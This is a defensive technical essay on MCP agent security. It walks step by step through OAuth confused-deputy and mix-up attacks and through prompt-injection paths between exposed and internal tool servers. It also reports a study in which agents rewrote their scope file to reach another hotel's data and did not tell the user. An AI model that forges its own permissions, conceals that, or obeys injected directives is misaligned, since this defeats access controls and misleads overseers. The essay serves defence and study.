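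| A fixed key | It knows the key | Which program it is, if several share the key |
| A certificate through mutual TLS | It can use the private key of a particular service | Which user or agent it is acting for, and whether an intruder controls it |
| A user's token with the right audience | It holds a token that permits this access | Whether somebody stole the token, and whether the user wanted this call |

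In many container systems, a helper program next to each container handles mutual TLS and attaches the container's certificate to every outgoing connection. An SSRF attack on the page reader would then produce a request with the page reader's genuine certificate, which makes the certificate another kind of ambient authority. If the customer records server accepted any certificate from the company's own platform, it would let the forged request in, so it also needs a rule that refuses the page reader.

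Certificates and user tokens work best together. Suppose a customer-records token leaks into a log that the page reader can open. Its audience is correct, so a customer-records server that checked only tokens would accept it from anyone. Requiring the host's certificate as well would stop an intruder in the page reader who has only the token. Another OAuth standard, RFC 8705, can tie a token to one certificate so that no other caller can use it.

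None of these credentials identifies the agent within the host. Tigera, which sells a product that gives each agent its own identity, correctly observes that two hundred agents behind one host share a single client identity. When a suspicious query appears in the customer-records server's log, the operator has to check the host's log to find out which agent made it and what that agent had been reading.

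### The flaw that MCP's documents call "confused deputy"

This narrower flaw affects tool servers that act as proxies for somebody else's service. Suppose the company adds a tool server that connects agents to an outside accounting service. The accounting service has its own authorization server, which knows this proxy by one fixed client ID, whoever is using it. According to Model Context Protocol, the attack requires four conditions:

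- The proxy uses that fixed ID for all its users.
- Clients can register with the proxy automatically, and each receives its own ID there.
- The accounting service's authorization server leaves a cookie in the user's browser after the first approval, so that it needn't ask again.
- The proxy doesn't ask the user to approve each new client before it passes the login on.

The attack then runs as follows.

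1. An employee connects to the accounting service through the proxy in the normal way and approves the access. The cookie in the employee's browser now records consent for the proxy's fixed ID.
2. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives the attacker's own website as the return address.
3. The attacker sends the employee a link that starts a login for this new client.
4. The employee clicks it, and the proxy passes the browser on to the accounting service's authorization server. That server sees the fixed ID and the cookie, and skips the consent page.
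5. The login completes, and the proxy sends its own authorization code to the new client's return address, which belongs to the attacker.
6. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and uses the accounting service as the employee.

The employee approved one client, but the cookie recorded approval of the proxy, which covers every client behind it. The usual OAuth protections don't stop this attack. PKCE prevents someone from using a code from a login they didn't start, but here the attacker started the login and has the verifier. The redirect URI matches the registered one because the attacker registered it. The token's audience is also correct, since the attacker wants a token for the proxy.

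To fix this, the proxy must obtain consent separately for each client. It must keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check that list before it contacts the accounting service. For a new client, it must show a consent page with the client's name, the permissions requested and the return address. The attacker chooses the client's name, so the return address is the better clue for the employee.

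The proxy protects each login with a random value called `state`, which it stores and later compares with the value that comes back. It must store this value only after the user has approved the client. Otherwise, an attacker could craft a link that bypasses the consent page and still passes the comparison. Each value must work only once and expire soon, for example after ten minutes.

The July 2026 revision deprecated automatic registration, but Model Context Protocol warns that the attack still applies to proxies that support automatic registration. The protocol's preferred replacement is a metadata document that the client's developer publishes on the web, with the document's address as the client ID. An attacker can publish one too, so a proxy that accepts these documents from any domain probably needs the same consent page.

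*Back to the Future*, a Black Hat presentation by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), describes related attacks across agents, tools and users. It examines services that manage OAuth connections for many agent developers, where a mistake about whose consent applies can affect all the agents that use the service.

### How the rules changed from 2025 to 2026

MCP had no authorization framework when Anthropic published it in November 2024. Dhamsania (2026) traces the revisions since then in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*.

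| Revision | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | First rules based on OAuth 2.1 |
| 18 June 2025 | Tool servers become resource servers, and clients must name the server a token is for |
| 25 November 2025 | Metadata documents become a recommended way to identify clients |
| 28 July 2026 | Clients must check the issuer, and automatic registration becomes deprecated |

The March 2025 rules required tool servers to validate tokens but didn't require clients to name the target server. They also allowed a tool server to act as its own authorization server. The June revision removed tool servers' responsibility for logging users in and issuing tokens (Parecki, 2025). It also required clients to name the target server, to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A tool server written to the March rules may therefore not check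 a token's audience, meaning the server it was issued for, and updating the host won't fix that.

The November revision also let clients ask for further scopes as they needed them. Model Context Protocol (2025) calls this incremental scope consent.

The issuer check introduced in July 2026 addresses mix-up attacks. OAuth developed in a setting where many applications used one authorization server, but an MCP host may deal with many authorization servers, including some it has just discovered. For example, a host might connect to the customer-records server and to a tool server that an attacker runs, each with its own authorization server.

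1. The client starts a login with the attacker's authorization server, which redirects the employee's browser to the company's.
2. The employee sees the company's usual login page and approves.
3. The company's authorization server returns a code to the client, which believes that it came from the attacker's.
4. The client sends the code and its verifier to the attacker's server to collect a token. The attacker can then exchange them for a token to the company's data.

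PKCE doesn't help here either, because the client hands over the verifier. Under the new rules, the client must record which authorization server it expects before it opens the browser. If the response contains an `iss` field, which names the server that issued the code, the client must check that it exactly matches the recorded server and stop if it doesn't. In the example, the response would name the company's server where the client expected the attacker's, so the client would not send the code.

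Checking `iss` prevents a mix-up only if the company's authorization server includes the field in its responses, which the specification recommends but doesn't yet require. A client must reject a response without `iss` if the expected authorization server has announced that it supports the field. But in a mix-up, the client expects a response from the attacker's server, which can announce that it doesn't support the field. The client would then accept a response without it. A future version of the Model Context Protocol is expected to close this gap by requiring clients to reject any response that omits `iss`, but operators can already turn the field on.

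Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also requires clients to store their registration credentials separately for each authorization server and never use them with another. Neither rule affects the example deployment as long as the host uses only that deployment's single authorization server, but both become important when an employee adds an outside tool server to the same host.

### Whether the 2026 revision shifts duties to implementers

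The same revision removed the protocol's sessions, and some security researchers argue that this left more of the work to developers. Maxim Zavodchik of the internet company Akamai told SecurityWeek that critical boundaries "are now entirely dependent on how developers implement them". Kale (2026) likewise argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the revision moves enforcement from the protocol to endpoints and developers.

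A tool server may have to remember state between calls, such as a half-finished order. It can no longer keep this state under the protocol's session identifier, but it can create a handle, a short string that it returns to the model and the model includes in later calls. Backslash Security points out that the handle appears in the conversation, whereas the session identifier never did. Injected text could get the model to reveal a handle or to use one that the attacker supplied.

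A handle should not work as a credential, so the headline of Kale's article goes too far. The Model Context Protocol prohibits servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication, and recommends storing each handle with the user's identity from the verified token. Another user who presented the handle would then get nothing. A server without authorization, however, has no verified identity to store, so anyone who can reach the server and learns the handle can use it.

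The old sessions weren't a dependable boundary either. Grafana's tool server accepted a session identifier that Fogel had made up. In a summary on its website, Akamai itself credits the revision with removing protocol-level session hijacking, unsolicited prompts from servers and weak authentication methods. The complaint about developers' duties is also older than the revision. Kim wrote in *MCP is Not Secure* (December 2025) that the protocol left security to implementers.

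The criticism is fair for state, because developers now have to design a check that they could previously have attached to a session, but it applies less well to the authorization changes. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) finds that these changes make existing trust relationships explicit and introduce no fundamentally new concepts. Client developers now have a rule to follow where they once had to decide whether to compare issuers or reuse credentials with another authorization server.

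Even a correctly stored handle does not protect against injected text that misleads the employee's own agent. If the employee has a half-finished refund open on the billing server, the misled agent can use the refund's handle to complete it. The handle and the token both belong to the employee, so the billing server would accept the request.

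## Limiting what one session can combine

Network segmentation and token checks do not stop a misled model from making calls it is permitted to make. To limit what those calls can do, the operator has to control which servers' text, data and tools are combined in one session.

### Counting the pairs in a context

In the example deployment, one host joins three exposed servers to five internal ones, so its context can connect 3 × 5 = 15 pairs. Segmentation closed these pairs on the network but has no effect on the context. In each pair, text from the exposed server can steer a call to the internal one, and data from the internal server can leave in a call to the exposed one.

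*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) contrasts AI agents with ordinary computers, which give each running program its own memory. In the agents it examined, tools that run one after another share a context, and no agent had a deliberate isolation policy. In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) mapped existing defences onto six layers of an MCP system. They found that most defences protect individual tools, while the host, which connects the servers, remains under-defended.

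Suppose the operator runs two hosts, one for each tier. The number of open pairs then depends on what the hosts send each other.

| Arrangement | Pairs that can steer an internal call | Pairs that can carry internal data out |
|---|---|---|
| One host with all eight servers | 15 | 15 |
| One host with only the page reader and the customer-records server | 1 | 1 |
| Two hosts that exchange nothing | 0 | 0 |
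| Two hosts, free text from exposed to internal only | 15 | 0 |
| Two hosts, free text from internal to exposed only | 0 | 15 |
| Two hosts, free text both ways | 15 | 15 |

These counts assume that an attacker can take over any exposed server. If the order-status server is not compromised, it returns no text written by outsiders, and only ten pairs let an attacker steer an internal call.

Free text sent to the internal host could still cause a data leak, even if no internal data returns to the exposed tier. The internal tier includes the outgoing-email server, so an instruction in the text could lead the internal model to email the records to the attacker.

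Connecting only the servers that a task needs takes little effort and removes fourteen of the fifteen pairs. For the address check, however, the attack uses the remaining pair.

### Separate agents with a typed channel

Two hosts can cooperate more safely if they exchange typed values, such as dates and numbers, instead of free text. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) presents an early system of this sort. Each application runs in its own process with its own model, and a central program called the hub connects them.

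1. The hub receives the employee's request. Its planner, which is also a model, decides which applications the task needs before any of them reads a web page.
2. The records agent starts work and finds that it needs something from the web. It can't contact the page agent directly, so ordinary code beside it asks the hub for that function.
3. The hub returns the format for the request and for the reply. It also compares the request with its own plan and warns the employee if the request is unexpected.
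4. The employee consents, and the hub passes the request to the page agent.
5. The page agent reads the page and replies. Ordinary code drops the reply if it doesn't fit the format, and the employee consents again before the hub passes it on.

A narrow format leaves little room for an instruction. A five-digit postcode has 100,000 possible values, or about 17 bits, whereas a 200-character text field can hold a prompt injection. A narrow format also slows data theft in the other direction. An agent that smuggled out a 200-character record as false postcodes would need about 100 messages, so limiting the number of messages would help.

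The weakness is that many tasks need text. Wu and colleagues could automate the checks for some types but left raw strings for the user to check, since no reliable detector of malicious instructions existed. They count web addresses among the types that software may be able to validate alone, which seems too generous because a valid address can carry a stolen record in its path. A street name is also a string, but the operator can send it to ordinary code that reports whether it matches the record and doesn't follow any instructions in the string.

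Wu and colleagues found that IsolateGPT completed the same benchmark tasks as a version without isolation and protected against the attacks they tried. It added less than 30% to the running time for 75.73% of queries. The system keeps an attack from spreading but doesn't protect an application from text that the application itself reads, so a hostile email can still mislead the email agent.

Newer designs place the boundary at other points. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes ceLLMate, which controls a browser agent's HTTP requests instead of its clicks, because any change to a website has to reach the site as a request. The same review covers a sandbox that groups an agent's actions into reversible units. In its own tests, the sandbox intercepted every high-risk command and undid every change, but no sandbox can reverse effects outside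 it, such as an email that someone has already read.

### Withdrawing tools after untrusted text

A single host can also keep both tiers and withdraw tools according to what the model has read. Information-flow control does this with two labels on every value, one for confidentiality (C) and one for integrity (I), meaning how far the system trusts the value's source. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, let data flow from a source to a destination only if

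C(source) ≤ C(destination) and I(source) ≥ I(destination).

Data can be sent to a destination only if the destination is cleared to receive it and the data is trustworthy enough to be used there. A value made from several others takes the highest confidentiality level and the lowest integrity level among them.

FIDES, an earlier system that Girrens and Wang describe, keeps one such pair of labels for the model's whole context and checks each tool call against it. Applied strictly, this rule blocks the address check in either order. Reading the web page first makes the context untrusted, so the host refuses the call to the customer-records server. Reading the record first makes the context confidential, so the host refuses the call to the page reader. The model can use either tier in a session, but not both, which amounts to choosing one of the two separate hosts at run time.

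SPA recovers some of these tasks by planning before it reads anything.

1. A planning model sees the employee's request and the list of tools, and writes the complete plan.
2. A checking program works through the plan and labels every value, including values that don't exist yet. It rejects the plan if any step would break the flow rule.
3. An interpreter runs the plan exactly as written. A separate model without tools extracts the address from the page.
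4. The planning model never sees the page, so an instruction on it can't add a step.

If the employee supplies the website's URL, the agent can follow this plan to read the page, read the record and show whether they agree. A plan that writes the address from the page into the record fails, as it would under Suresh and Gao's rule for untrusted values. The planner also can't revise the plan in response to unexpected content. If the page says that the office has moved and links to another page, the agent follows the link only if the plan already contained that step.

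Girrens and Wang tested SPA with the small model GPT-5.4-nano on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. They also split the tasks into several requests so that stored results could carry an attack from one request to the next.

| Tasks | Label checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
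| Single request | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The label checks stopped the four attacks, out of 949 on single requests, that still succeeded without them, but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. Planning first may have provided most of the protection, but every configuration included it, so the experiment doesn't measure its effect. The attacks also came from one fixed method that mostly tries to redirect the agent. Labels are more useful against a false bank account in an otherwise correct plan, which these attacks seldom tested.

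About 53% of single-request runs with labels stopped at the check, typically because the plan passed a tool's untrusted output to an action that required trusted input. Girrens and Wang suggest labelling individual fields, or raising a value's integrity after an explicit check, such as an employee confirming the new postal address by telephone.

Another option is to restrict only where a session can send data. Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, tested a budget that applies this limit once the session has read sensitive data. The budget stopped plain-text leaks, but it also blocked unrelated work, such as sending a partner a meeting summary after the agent had read a private calendar entry.

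With sealed reads, the model receives an opaque reference instead of the sensitive text, and trusted code checks the destination before inserting the text. In Liu's tests on real MCP servers, this blocked every leak through a reference and let unrelated work continue. It also blocked a legitimate request to display the text, and it couldn't stop a model from sending text the model had already seen elsewhere.

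### Tools that cannot name other data

A tool can also limit what a misled model can read by leaving out the argument that selects whose data to read. Baig and colleagues compared this design with the conventional one, which keeps the argument and validates it, in 373 trials of hotel software with eight model configurations. The user was allowed to see data for three hotels and was working on one. Some trials contained a prompt injection, and in others the user gave a plausible reason for wanting another hotel's figures, such as comparing properties.

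| Tool | Trials | Trials with an observed attempt | Served by the tool | Obtained by forging the scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated hotel argument | 41 | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| No hotel argument | 56 | 24 | 0 | 12 |
| Validated argument, with an instruction to stay within one hotel | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the validated argument, the tool served all 26 out-of-scope attempts. The other 15 trials used three GPT-5.6 models, which declined. There were also no leaks with the written instruction, which clearly changed the behaviour of Claude Opus 5. Without the instruction, that model had made the attempt in all 18 of its trials. But with no failures in 33 trials, the true failure rate could still be about 10%, and the test didn't include the older models that complied most readily with injections.

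Resistance to injections varied just as much. With the validated argument, an instruction disguised as a system directive worked in all 18 trials on GPT-5.4-mini and all 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but in none of the 13 on Claude or the 15 on the GPT-5.6 models. An operator who relies on the model to refuse could lose that protection by changing models.

Without the argument, agents could not specify the request in any tool call. Twelve of the 56 trials nevertheless returned another hotel's data. The test stored the session's scope in an ordinary text file, and these agents had a command line. Five wrote a new scope file, seven changed the existing one, and all twelve then called the tool again. Eleven of these trials used Gemini and one used GPT-5.4-mini. None of the agents mentioned the change in its answer to the user.

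Removing an argument therefore protects data only if the agent can't change the scope by some other route. In the real hotel system, the scope is part of a signed token. When Baig and colleagues widened the scope in a token without re-signing it, the server refused the token. The operator also has to consider every other tool the agent holds. In the example deployment, if a repository contains the deployment's settings and changes take effect automatically, a misled model could widen its own scope by editing a file through the source-code server.

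Removing the command line would have prevented these forgeries, but access to one didn't always lead to forgery. Claude forged nothing in 15 trials with a command line or in 15 without. The operator controls which tools an agent has, but a model's tendency to misuse them may change with the next release.

The same design works for some actions. An email tool could take only the message text from the model and get the recipient from the customer record already in scope. A misled model could still send that customer something embarrassing, but it couldn't email the attacker. The page reader can't work this way, because its purpose is to open addresses that nobody knew in advance.

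This approach also blocks useful work. A manager with permission to see three hotels may have a good reason to compare them. With the narrow tool, the manager has to start a session with a wider scope, and ordinary software, rather than the model, grants that scope.

### What a gateway can check

A gateway sits between the clients and the tool servers, so the operator can apply one set of rules to every call. The simplest rule is a list of allowed tools. A gateway in one Docker example offers only two servers, Brave and Wikipedia, and four of their tools. The operator of the example deployment could give each kind of task its own list. The list for a refund session might include no exposed server, which would leave none of the fifteen pairs open.

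A gateway can also authorize calls by two of the required headers, `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name`, according to Model Context Protocol. If a server publishes arguments such as a region or a tenant as headers, the gateway can apply rules to those too, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. These rules are safe only if the headers match the body. Otherwise, an attacker who writes requests directly could name a harmless tool in the header and a refund in the body. In Liu's tests, two more attacks succeeded when the check for such mismatches was missing. The check does not detect the attack through the model's context, because the client writes matching headers.

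A gateway also affects how many tool descriptions the model sees. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven gateways. Four list every tool at the start, and three let the model look up tools as it needs them. With GPT-5.4, injections through tools and their surroundings succeeded 47.2% of the time on average with the full list and 30.9% with lookup. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks either way (87.2% and 85.1%).

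Nearly all of the improvement was against injections that came through the tools themselves. Lookup keeps many of these out of the context, but it made no clear difference to hostile text in the environment, such as on a web page. Lookup also depends on a capable model. With GPT-5.1 in the same agent software, average task completion was 47.5% with lookup and 75.3% with the full list. One gateway had the lowest attack rate in that test mainly because its agent failed at most tasks, including the attacker's.

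The main objection to gateways is that they concentrate authority. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) proposes a design in which a client logs in once and the gateway finds the right credential for each server. Anyone who can direct the gateway can use all of those credentials, which makes the gateway a confused deputy like the clients it replaces. An intruder who takes it over gains access to both tiers.

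A gateway doesn't help with a misled model, which can send requests through it without ever holding a credential. It does have real advantages. Docker points out that its gateway fetches credentials from a secret store when a tool runs, so they needn't sit in every client's settings. The operator can also cancel a departing employee's access in one place. Defenders of the gateway can reply that the credentials were already together, since one host holds all eight in the example deployment.

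A stronger response is to divide authority between the gateway and the tool servers. Liu compared a central system with a design in which the gateway checks the caller and any approval, while the tool server checks whether that caller may use the requested resource. Both blocked all 18 scripted violations and completed all 25 legitimate tasks. Liu wrote both systems and the test cases, which makes the perfect scores less impressive, but they still suggest that having the checks matters more than where they run. If each server also verifies the user's own token, the gateway can't grant access that the user lacks. The operator could go further and run one gateway per tier, each with only that tier's credentials.

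Liu also tried the two controllers on 24 AgentDojo tasks with live models. A DeepSeek model carried out four of the attacker's goals without a controller and none with either controller. GPT-6.1-sol never attempted an attack, so the controllers only hindered it. In runs without an attack, it completed 19 tasks with no controller, 16 with the gateway design and 17 with the central one. Many of the refused calls differed from the permitted ones in a date, a title or a channel name.

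### Asking the user

A host or gateway can pause before a sensitive call and ask the employee to confirm it. The protocol now lets a tool server do this too. The server replies that it needs input, and the client repeats the call with the employee's answer attached.

People often approve approval requests without reading them properly, a habit that *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls alert fatigue. When agents delegate to each other, the "user" asked to approve may be another agent. In one of Liu's configurations, which relied on approval prompts and basic connection checks, 11 of 18 attacks succeeded when a simulated operator approved everything. When the operator declined everything, three attacks still succeeded, and the agent completed only 14 of 25 legitimate tasks.

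Confirmation works better as an extra condition than as a source of permission. In Liu's design, an approval can't authorize a call that the user had no right to make. It also applies to one exact request, expires, and works only once, so an attacker can't get approval for a small refund and reuse it for a large one. The operator should require confirmation only for actions that send data out or change something. Ordinary code should copy the recipient and amount from the call into the confirmation request, because a misled model might describe the refund as an address check.

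### Records that explain a call

Suppose the customer-records server logs a request for all 5,000 records. The log entry is the same whether the employee asked for a mailing list or a web page misled the model. Krakauer and Schaad (2026) note in *Where Does MCP Security End?* that a server's log is reliable for its own activity but can't show a chain of calls across several servers. An investigator needs records from three places.

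| Record | Kept by | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's identity and request | Host | What the task was |
| Every tool result, with its source and time | Host | What the model had read before the call |
| The tool, its exact arguments and the scope in force | Gateway | What the call asked for |
| The rule that allowed the call, and any approval | Gateway | Why it went ahead |
| The data returned or changed | Tool server | What the call did |

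All five need a common session identifier and a number for each call. The protocol no longer has sessions, so the host's ordinary code should assign the identifier. A request may include a client name, but this is only a description and doesn't prove who sent the request.

With these records, an investigator can trace where an argument came from. If a refund call contains a bank account that appears on a web page but not in the employee's request, the page is the likely cause. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) automates this search by looking for a tool's text, including decoded versions, in the places where a model would read it, but it would miss text that the model has reworded. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) is stricter and counts an attack only when the trace runs from the hostile content through the resulting call to a confirmed effect.

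A matching trace doesn't prove that the page caused the call, because the model might have made the call without it. The investigator can replay the recorded context with and without the page, but needs several runs of each because the model's output varies.

The log can also attribute calls to the wrong session. Some agents in the hotel experiment used a session file that belonged to a neighbouring trial. The server recorded their calls under the name in that file, so one trial appeared to have leaked data when it had not. Baig and colleagues found these cases by comparing times. A log should therefore record which program made the connection as well as whose credential it presented.

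Their first detector for forged scopes had a similar gap. It looked for calls that used an unexpected file and found only five of the twelve forgeries, because the other seven agents had edited the file they were meant to use. Checking the scope in force at each call found all twelve. That check works only if the agent can't also edit the log, so the log should be stored where none of the agent's tools can write. The log will also contain customer records and hostile text, so an operator who has an agent read it creates another exposed server.
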